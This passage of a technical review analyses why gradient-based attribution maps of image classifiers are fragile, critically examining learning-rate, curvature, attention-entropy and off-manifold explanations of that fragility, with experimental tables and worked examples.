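The output depends on the input $x$ only through the values $W_1x$ (plus biases) that the first layer passes on, and a change in $W_1$ affects these values too. For a logit $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\|\nabla_xz\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}z\|.$$

If the output is insensitive to the first layer's weights $W_1$, it is also insensitive to the input $x$, unless $W_1$ is large or $x$ is small.

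Each layer gives a similar inequality. Write $h_{l-1}$ for the input to layer $l$ and $\theta$ for all the weights together. Adding up the inequalities gives

$$c(x)\,\|\nabla_xz\|^2\le\|\nabla_\theta z\|^2,\qquad c(x)=\sum_l\frac{\|h_{l-1}\|^2}{\|W_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_xh_{l-1}\|^2}.$$

Mehrpanah and colleagues take this bound from earlier work, including *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022). In that paper, Dherin, Munn and colleagues argue that several common training methods, including those that favour flat minima, limit how much a network's output varies with its input.

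For the square loss, combining this bound with Wu and Su's gives an upper limit of $2/(\eta c)$ on a quantity that Mehrpanah and colleagues use in place of the input curvature. In their Proposition 1, they claim that, of two networks trained at different constant learning rates, the one with the higher rate has an input Hessian with a smaller (or roughly equal) largest eigenvalue on average. They make three assumptions:

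- SGD has nearly converged to a stable minimum;
- the loss has second derivatives with respect to both the weights and the input;
- $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises.

### How much Proposition 1 establishes

The proposition compares two curvatures, but the theory only provides an upper limit for each. Mehrpanah and colleagues train ResNet-50 with learning rates of 0.005 and 0.5, for which the limits on the trace are 400 and 4. If the trace is 3 in the first network and 4 in the second, both limits hold, yet the network with the higher learning rate has the greater curvature. According to the proof, the gap between the trace and its limit shrinks as the learning rate rises. In this example, the gap shrinks from 397 to zero even though the curvature increases. The conclusion would follow if both networks were close to their limits, but Mehrpanah and colleagues deliberately chose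 the lower rate to be below the edge of stability.

A more serious problem is that the bound covers the slope of the logits instead of their curvature. The Hessian of a log-probability has one part made of products of the logits' first derivatives and another made of their second derivatives. Mehrpanah and colleagues neglect the second part because it vanishes for confident predictions. But the first part vanishes too. With two classes, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the logits, $p_1$ the probability of the predicted class and $v$ the difference between the logit gradients. The Hessian of the negative log-probability is

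$$p_1(1-p_1)\,vv^\top-(1-p_1)\,\nabla_x^2(z_1-z_2).$$

Both terms shrink in proportion to $1-p_1$, so greater confidence does not justify dropping the second. With two classes, as shown earlier, the first term never changes the gradient's direction. In that case, the proposition bounds the part of the Hessian that leaves a rescaled map unchanged and omits the part that can change it. With more classes, the first term can change the gradient's direction somewhat.

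Wu and Su's theorem also relies on restrictive assumptions about training, namely the square loss, zero training error and one example per step. Mehrpanah and colleagues expect cross-entropy to behave similarly, but in their experiments they gradually reduced the learning rate, blended pairs of training images and their labels, and stopped training when the loss reached a chosen threshold. The network may therefore be far from a stable minimum with zero loss.

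The assumption about $c$ matters because the sharpness of a minimum depends on how the scale of the weights is distributed across layers. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the function unchanged but changes the weight Hessian. Flatness in the weights therefore can't determine input curvature by itself, and $c$ has to account for the difference. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the assumption on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, but not on the larger networks. In the MNIST network, $c$ rose with the learning rate, most clearly late in training.

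A large learning rate may also affect what a network learns. According to *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), the stability limit speeds up learning on some groups of training examples and suppresses it on others. Any change in the maps could therefore be partly due to the network learning different features.

### Seven training conditions

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette in six ways, and also replaced the activations of the ordinary networks after training. (They also studied maps built from attention weights.) Their sensitivity measure is

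$$R=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left\|\frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|}-\frac{e(x+\delta)}{\|e(x+\delta)\|}\right\|-\gamma\,\|l(x)-l(x+\delta)\|,$$

where $e$ is the map and $l$ the list of log-probabilities. Apart from the small last term, $R$ equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two maps. A value of 0.10 is a turn of about 6 degrees, and 0.61 a turn of about 36 degrees.

The table shows results for the gradient explanation. Accuracy is measured on validation images, and each sensitivity is an average over 500 images. The noise column uses random perturbations instead of an attack.

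| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50, attack | ResNet-50, noise | ViT accuracy | ViT, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77 ± 3% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 67 ± 1% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activation during training | 75 ± 5% | 0.10 ± 0.21 | 0.15 ± 0.19 | 63 ± 2% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation after training | 10 ± 0% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.11 | 59 ± 1% | 0.06 |
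| "Explicit curvature" penalty | 84 ± 3% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 0.15 ± 0.16 | 74 ± 2% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78 ± 2% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 0.19 ± 0.02 | 68 ± 1% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 ± 4% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 0.15 ± 0.10 | 66 ± 2% | 0.10 |
| High learning rate | 83 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 0.15 ± 0.15 | 73 ± 1% | 0.07 |

For ResNet-50, the high learning rate gave the same stability under attack as the explicit penalty, with nearly the same accuracy. Using a high learning rate adds no computation, while the penalty makes training about four times slower. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also need an extra backward pass per step.

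The transformer has little room for improvement because its sensitivity is already only 0.11. A single high learning rate made its training unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues set the high rate to 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classification layer. The low rate was 0.001.

The spreads for ResNet-50 are often larger than the averages. Since $R$ can hardly be negative, most maps barely moved and a few moved a lot. The difference between 0.61 and 0.10 is still far too large to be due to the choice of 500 images. However, the significance tests compare images, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

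The ordinary network is also a weak baseline. Its learning rate was a hundred times lower than that of the high-rate network, and its accuracy was six percentage points lower. Several of the other methods diverge at higher rates, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used the low rate for all of them. The table therefore compares a network trained at a well-tuned learning rate with methods applied at a poorly tuned one.

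The adversarial training was extremely weak. For ResNet-50, it changed each standardised pixel value by at most 0.0001, which is less than a fiftieth of a brightness step. The perturbed images were almost identical to the originals, so adding their loss to the ordinary loss nearly doubled the total, and therefore the size of each SGD step. By Mehrpanah and colleagues' own argument, this higher effective learning rate could account for some of the drop to 0.21.

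### Perfect stability at chance accuracy

Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with softplus at $\beta=1$ and left the weights unchanged. This produced the most stable maps in the table, with sensitivity under attack falling to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. For an input of zero, softplus at $\beta=1$ outputs 0.69 instead of zero, and the weights had not been trained with such offsets.

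In Dombrowski and colleagues' β-smoothing, the original network still makes the predictions and a smoothed copy provides the explanations. A user would therefore not see this loss of accuracy, even though the explanation would come from a copy that no longer recognises the images. Mehrpanah and colleagues report accuracy as well as sensitivity because this copy would rank first on sensitivity alone.

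Using softplus during training as well brought accuracy back up to 75% and gave a sensitivity of 0.10, the same as with the high learning rate. A smooth activation can therefore make the maps more stable without making the network useless, if the weights can adapt to it.

### What the comparison says about curvature

The "explicit curvature" penalty is the squared length of the input gradient of the correct class's log-probability, so it penalises slope, unlike the Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues. Like SSR, it can shrink the log-probability's Hessian without making a rescaled map steadier. The value of 0.11 is therefore evidence about gradient regularisation, and the table has no result for a Hessian penalty.

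SAM is the most direct test of the proposed mechanism, that flat minima make maps stable, because it steers training towards flat minima. At each step, it looks for the nearby weights with the highest loss and uses the gradient from there. It reduced sensitivity only to 0.30 on ResNet-50 and to 0.10 on the transformer. This result doesn't support the idea that flatness is the main cause, although SAM may have found minima that were less flat than those reached with the high learning rate.

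In an experiment on MNIST, Mehrpanah and colleagues used attribution sensitivity as a stand-in for input curvature and found that it was lower at higher learning rates from early in training. They never measured the input Hessian directly. Because attribution sensitivity is a measure of stability, the result can't show that lower curvature caused the stability. For ResNet-50, they report that gradient norms fell as the learning rate rose, which fits the bound on slope.

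### A weak attack

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain log-probabilities instead of logits so that a ReLU network has nonzero second derivatives that the attack can use. These derivatives don't capture the network's kinks, and for confident predictions among many classes they mostly measure changes in the gradient's length. The attack may therefore fail to find perturbations that would change the map considerably.

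The attack was also short, with ten steps of size 0.01 and a maximum distance of 1 on standardised inputs. If the step size is the distance moved, ten steps cover at most a tenth of that maximum. Even the full distance, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, would change each value by less than half a brightness level. However, the attack is barely penalised for changing the output, since with $\gamma=10^{-4}$ a change of 100 in the log-probabilities lowers $R$ by only 0.01.

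The noise results are another reason for doubt. For ResNet-50 with the high learning rate, sensitivity was 0.15 under random noise but only 0.10 under attack. Noise also did more damage than the attack with the explicit penalty and in both softplus networks. A random perturbation can't do more damage than the worst one of the same size, so either the noise was larger than the attack or the attack failed to find the worst perturbations. For Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, noise did more damage even in the ordinary network (0.25 and 0.20, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 under attack).

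Under noise, the high learning rate reduced the gradient map's sensitivity from 0.23 to 0.15, much less than the sixfold reduction under attack. For the transformer, sensitivity under noise fell from 0.05 to 0.01. These reductions don't depend on the attack finding the right direction, so they are better evidence that the learning rate affects stability.

### Smaller datasets

Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated the attacks on CIFAR-10 and on STL10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels. They used smaller networks, including the vision transformer ViT-Tiny.

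| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | STL10, ResNet-34 | STL10, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Explicit penalty | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| SAM | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| High learning rate | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The high learning rate lowered the average in all four cases, but both ResNets improved far less than ResNet-50 did on Imagenette, and the transformer on STL10 barely improved. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the transformer's result to the small training set, on which it did not converge reliably. SAM and the explicit penalty each made the CIFAR-10 ResNet's maps less stable, so neither flatter minima nor a gentler slope reliably stabilizes maps.

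In a separate series of ResNet-50 tests with different softplus settings, sensitivity was lowest at intermediate learning rates and rose again at the highest rates.

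## Fragility that curvature does and does not predict

If curvature makes gradient maps fragile, we should be able to predict which networks and images have fragile maps by measuring curvature, even when the networks weren't trained to lower it.

### Small images and large ones

The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues changed ImageNet maps more than CIFAR-10 maps, as their dimension argument predicts. But they used a different network for each dataset, so the difference may have nothing to do with image size.

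The overlap measure also gives higher scores by chance on the smaller images. On CIFAR-10 it compares the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, and on ImageNet the top 1,000 of about 50,000. Two unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top pixels on CIFAR-10 but only 2% on ImageNet. Rank correlation, the other measure, does not have this bias.

The ordinary networks of Mehrpanah and colleagues show no steady trend with image size. The convolutional networks' maps were most sensitive to attack on the largest images, while the transformers' maps were least sensitive on those images. This doesn't contradict the dimension argument, which predicts that sensitivity won't grow with image size when the attack has a fixed Euclidean length, as it did here. The networks again differed between datasets. A clean test would train one architecture on the same photographs at several resolutions.

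### The worst direction for the map

Ghorbani and colleagues described the direction that changes the map fastest on CIFAR-10 as orthogonal to the direction that changes the class score fastest. To measure the angle, they replaced ReLU with softplus and retrained their network, and its accuracy stayed at 73%.

The score changes fastest along the gradient, which is perpendicular to the level set. The step that damages the map most is therefore along the level set, where the output stays unchanged to first order. The geodesic theorem is about this kind of movement.

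To first order, the gradient changes fastest along the Hessian's top eigenvector $v$, for which $Hv=\lambda v$, and the change also points along $v$. Because $v$ is at right angles to the gradient, this change turns the gradient without lengthening it. The level set's curvature along $v$ is $|\lambda|/\|\nabla g\|$, which is the normalised curvature. Normalised curvature is usually only an upper bound on the level set's principal curvatures, but here the largest one equals it.

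In the single-neuron model, the gradient is parallel to the direction that changes it fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues show that this is not true in a network with one hidden layer, $g(x)=\sum_j a_j\varphi(w_j\cdot x)$, whose weight vectors are orthogonal. There, the gradient is a mixture of all the weight vectors, while the direction that changes it fastest is a single one of them. They conclude only that the two directions are not parallel, but the angle between them can also be calculated from this setup. If $N$ units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle is $1/\sqrt N$, so the angle is 45 degrees for two units and 84 degrees for 100.

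Angles close to 90 degrees are also common in high dimensions. Two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images are typically within about a degree of perpendicular. The angle also doesn't depend on how strongly the level set bends, so an almost flat level set could give the same result. The measurement shows that an attacker can change the map while keeping the output constant, but not that the level set bends sharply enough for a small step to change the map much.

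The result also depends on explaining a class score rather than the loss. For the loss of an ordinary ResNet-18, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine between the gradient and the Hessian's top eigenvector that corresponds to an angle of only about 65 degrees. The Hessian of the loss contains products of logit gradients, which pull its top eigenvector towards the gradient.

### Measured curvature of decision boundaries

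Paiton and colleagues computed principal curvatures for trained networks, but on decision boundaries. They started from a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image and searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. The curvature analysis used 50 images and ten such directions per image.

At each boundary point, they take the difference $F$ between the two tied logits and write one input coordinate as a function of the others, whose graph is the boundary. The first and second derivatives of this function give the shape operator, a matrix whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. The result should match what the earlier level-set formula gives for $F$.

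The networks used ELU, an activation that equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z-1$ otherwise. The Hessian does not capture jumps in the gradient, but ELU's slope is continuous, so the gradient has none.

Paiton and colleagues found that:

- every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures;
- curvature was much larger in the directions found by the attack than in random directions;
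- adversarial training flattened the boundary, with a smaller effect in random directions;
- the training method mattered more than the architecture or the test accuracy.

They did not measure any attributions, but their curvatures exactly describe one kind of explanation, the gradient of $F$ at the boundary, which shows what favours one class over another. The evidence is indirect for explanations of a single class score at the original photograph, although the boundary can be very close to the photograph. A perturbation of length 0.1 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 51%, so the boundary was within that distance for almost half of the images.

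If level sets at the photograph behave like the boundary, random noise is a poor test of how fragile a map is. It would mostly miss the directions with high curvature, so it would understate both the fragility of ordinary networks and the benefit of adversarial training.

### Comparing images one at a time

Correlating curvature with fragility across images in one network would test the geometric account more strongly than comparing networks. One would measure the curvature at each photograph and then attack its gradient map. Because the network is the same for every image, differences in weights, training or architecture could not explain why some maps turn further than others. Ghorbani and colleagues measured fragility but did not relate it to the curvature at each image, and Paiton and colleagues measured curvature but not attributions.

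Wang and Kong's CIFAR-10 results allow a cruder comparison between networks. Their Hessian-based bound on the angle and the angle reached under attack have a rank correlation of 0.77 across the six training methods. Six networks are too few to rule out chance, and the methods also changed properties other than curvature.

The outcome of an image-level test would depend on which measure of curvature it used. The plain Hessian would be a poor choice, because it misses ReLU kinks and includes changes in the gradient's length that rescaling removes. A fair test would measure how much the level set bends over the distance the attack covers.

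### Different maps of the same network

Curvature is a property of the function the network computes, so it can't by itself explain why two explanation methods differ in stability on the same network. In Dombrowski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, for example, noise changed the LRP maps far less than the gradient maps.

The likely reason is the way LRP shares out relevance. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, use a version that passes relevance only through positive weights in every layer but the first. A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ gives unit $i$ in the layer below the amount

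$$\frac{x_i\,w^+_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k\,w^+_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w^+_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU unit that is about to switch off has an activation close to zero, so it already receives almost no relevance. As long as the sum in the denominator stays away from zero, the map doesn't jump when the unit switches.

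We can see the difference on the earlier network $3\max(0,\,2u+x_2)$ with $u=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ if we keep $x_2$ at 0.5, apply the positive-weight rule in every layer, and lower $x_1$ past the kink.

| $x_1$ | First feature's share, gradient | First feature's share, LRP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.51 | 67% | 4% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 0% |

The LRP map is steadier partly because the rule ignores a negative weight. Where $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, raising $x_2$ lowers the output through that weight, so ignoring it gives $x_2$ positive relevance.

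LRP is not stable under every rule. Anders and colleagues point out that another common version, which keeps the negative weights, is equivalent to Gradient×Input in ReLU networks, so it jumps at the same kinks as the gradient. Stability under noise also doesn't guarantee stability under attack. Ghorbani and colleagues showed in a smaller experiment on 100 ImageNet photographs that their attack also works on Deep Taylor Decomposition, a relative of LRP.

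Integrated Gradients was the hardest method for Ghorbani and colleagues to attack on both datasets, and here curvature does help to explain the difference. Moving the image $x$ by $\delta$ moves the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline $\bar x$ by only $t\delta$, so the average gradient along the line changes by about

$$\int_0^1 t\,H\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big)\,\delta\,dt.$$

If the Hessian is the same along the whole line, this is half the change in the plain gradient. If the Hessian varies, contributions from different parts of the line can cancel. The method therefore depends on an average of the curvature along the line, so a sharp bend right next to the photograph has little effect.

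### Gaps between scores

Rankings can change even when the scores barely do. Suppose feature $i$ has a score of $h_i$ and ranks above feature $j$ with a score of $h_j$. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the difference between them by at most $\sqrt2\,\|H\|_2\,\|\delta\|$, so the two features can swap places only if

$$\|\delta\|\ge\frac{h_i-h_j}{\sqrt2\,\|H\|_2}.$$

With a spectral norm of 2.5, as in the two-neuron softplus example, a gap of 0.2 is safe from any step shorter than about 0.057. For a gap of 0.001, that limit is about 0.0003. The curvature is the same in both cases, but the ranking is 200 times easier to disturb in the second. A stable ranking therefore needs wide gaps as well as low curvature. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this requirement.

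A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so if the scores have a similar spread, the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are about 49 times smaller. Many pixels will therefore score just above or below the cut-off for the top 1,000, where a tiny change can move them across. This helps explain why random noise reshuffled the top pixels on ImageNet without much changing the overall shape of the maps. It is also a reason, apart from curvature, for larger images to look more fragile on this measure.

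### Attention maps and entropy

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches. For every patch, each attention layer uses softmax to compute positive weights over all the patches that sum to one. Some explanation methods use these weights as importance scores. The network computes the weights directly, and they are not derivatives of its output, so their own first derivatives determine how fast a small perturbation changes them. There is no reason to expect the Hessian of the class score to predict the stability of these explanations.

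Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that entropy sets the limit. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread, and is highest when every patch gets the same weight. Let $A$ be the attention weights for the original image, and let $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ be the lowest entropy the layer can reach. Their Proposition 2 concerns the sensitivity

$$R(A)=\max_{A'}\|A'-A\|_2,$$

where $A'$ ranges over the attacked weights, whose entropy must exceed $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$. It states that $R(A)$ falls as $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ rises. The reasoning is that a higher minimum rules out the most concentrated maps, which leaves the attacker fewer maps to reach.

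With two patches, for example, a minimum entropy of 0.47 bits allows weights as uneven as 90% and 10%. The most an attack could do is swap them, which is a change of length 1.13. With a minimum of 0.97 bits, the weights can be no more uneven than 60% and 40%, and the largest possible change has length 0.28.

This limits what any attack could achieve, however large the perturbation, because the proposition does not depend on the perturbation's size. For small perturbations, low entropy can even make the map more stable. With two patches and softmax weights $p$ and $1-p$, the derivative of $p$ with respect to the difference between the patches' scores is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 when one patch has 99% of the weight. So a low minimum entropy makes large changes possible, but does not imply that a small perturbation can cause them.

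Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the proposition to training through a result by Zhai and colleagues (2023), which says that a lower limit on the attainable entropy shrinks roughly exponentially as the attention layer's weight matrices grow. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that these matrices were larger at higher learning rates. A high learning rate should therefore leave attention maps less protected, even though it made gradient maps steadier. The measurements fit this prediction, since the map from the first attention layer of a ViT-B/16 was more sensitive to attack when the attention weights were further from uniform.

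To test whether normalisation is responsible, they replaced softmax with a kernelised form of attention. Each patch has a query vector and a key vector, and softmax attention turns the dot products between queries and keys into weights that sum to one. The kernelised version applies a function such as GELU to every entry of these vectors and uses their dot products directly, so the weights need not sum to one. With GELU, a higher learning rate made the attention maps steadier on Imagenette.

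The result supports a role for normalisation, but removing normalisation wasn't enough. Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried ReLU, softplus and other functions, and report that the benefit depends strongly on which function is used. On STL10, which has a small training set, kernelised attention made sensitivity on test images harder to control. Replacing softmax also changes what the network learns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy limit.

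### Gradients off the data manifold

Anders and colleagues start from the training data instead of the shape of the function. Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel combinations. Researchers usually assume that they lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions, $d$, than the input space, $D$. Training examples show how the output should change along this surface, but not in the $D-d$ directions that leave it.

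This freedom is enough to produce almost any gradient map. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier $g$ with bounded derivatives and any target map, another classifier agrees with $g$ everywhere on the manifold and has a gradient map close to the target. If the entries of both maps lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference between the maps is at most $d/D$. For FashionMNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of clothing, they approximate the manifold with 30 dimensions, so the limit is 30/784, or about 0.04.

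The proof uses local coordinates in which the first $d$ run along the manifold and the others are zero on it. It writes $g$ as a function of the first $d$ coordinates and adds a term $v_ix_i$ for each of the others. These terms vanish on the manifold, so they don't change the output there, but they set the derivative in direction $i$ to $v_i$, which can be any smooth function of position on the manifold. The rest of the proof joins these local constructions smoothly.

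A loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income 0.1, so gender has 90% of the importance. Tax is then added as a third feature, always equal to 0.4 times income. Since $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{tax}$ is zero for every real applicant, adding 1,000 times this expression to the model changes none of their decisions. But the weights on gender, income and tax become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, and gender's share of the importance falls to less than 0.1%.

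Anders and colleagues fine-tuned copies of image classifiers to keep the same outputs while producing explanation maps shaped like the number 42. On test images, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the new maps and the target was around 0.8. Accuracy fell by at most about 0.15 percentage points on MNIST and 0.25 on FashionMNIST, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10.

Their remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the manifold. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they fit a flat surface through an image and its nearest neighbours in the training set, and project the map onto it. CIFAR-10 images have no close enough neighbours, so for that dataset they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They estimate the manifold's directions from the directions in which the autoencoder's reconstruction can vary. This took about 48 hours on four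 graphics processors.

In the loan example, projection gives the original and manipulated models identical maps, with about 88% of the importance on gender. For the image classifiers, it made the maps of the original and manipulated networks look similar again. The projected maps were also less noisy, and they were harder to manipulate even when Anders and colleagues trained a network specifically for that purpose.

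### A rival to curvature or a source of it

The loan model shows that off-manifold freedom can exist without fragility. Both versions of the model are linear before the final sigmoid, which is where Anders and colleagues take the gradient. With no curvature there, each version gives every applicant the same map. The manipulated map is misleading, but no change to the input can alter it.

To see how off-manifold freedom can produce fragility, suppose that all the data lie on the line $x_2=0$ and the output should equal $x_1$. The following three functions fit the data perfectly.

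| Function | Gradient on the line | Second feature's share |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $(1,\,0)$ | 0% everywhere |
| $x_1+5x_2$ | $(1,\,5)$ | 83% everywhere |
| $x_1+x_2\sin(100x_1)$ | $(1,\,\sin(100x_1))$ | between 0% and 50% |

The first two have different maps, but both maps are perfectly stable. In the third, moving 0.016 along the line from the origin turns the gradient by 45 degrees. The off-manifold part of the gradient varies from point to point, and this variation is curvature that a test set on the line could not reveal.

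The two accounts are therefore compatible. Curvature determines how far the map can turn for a given function, while the off-manifold account explains why training doesn't rule out highly curved functions. If the data lie on a flat 30-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional space, they determine only a 30-by-30 block of the Hessian, about 0.15% of its entries. This fits the finding that a penalty could reduce the Hessian norm about 60-fold with no loss of accuracy, since much of the curvature may have been in directions the data didn't constrain.

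The theorem doesn't explain why trained networks would have this curvature, because the function $x_1$ fits the data just as well. Anders and colleagues suggest that the off-manifold components of a gradient are essentially random. For data on a flat subspace through the origin, the randomness comes from initialization. Each step of gradient descent changes a first-layer unit's weights by a linear combination of training inputs, so without weight decay, the component of the weights orthogonal to every training input keeps its random initial value. Weight decay shrinks this component, which may be one reason it made maps steadier under noise. Photographs do not lie on a flat subspace, so for them this explanation is only a plausible guess.

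Anders and colleagues changed the model, not the inputs, so their results don't show how much of the fragility under input perturbations comes from off-manifold components. One could measure this by attacking the inputs of an ordinary network and comparing how much the full and projected maps change direction. If the projected maps barely turned, most of the harmful curvature would involve directions that the training data don't constrain. If they turned as much as the full maps, the network would also curve sharply along the manifold, where training does constrain it.
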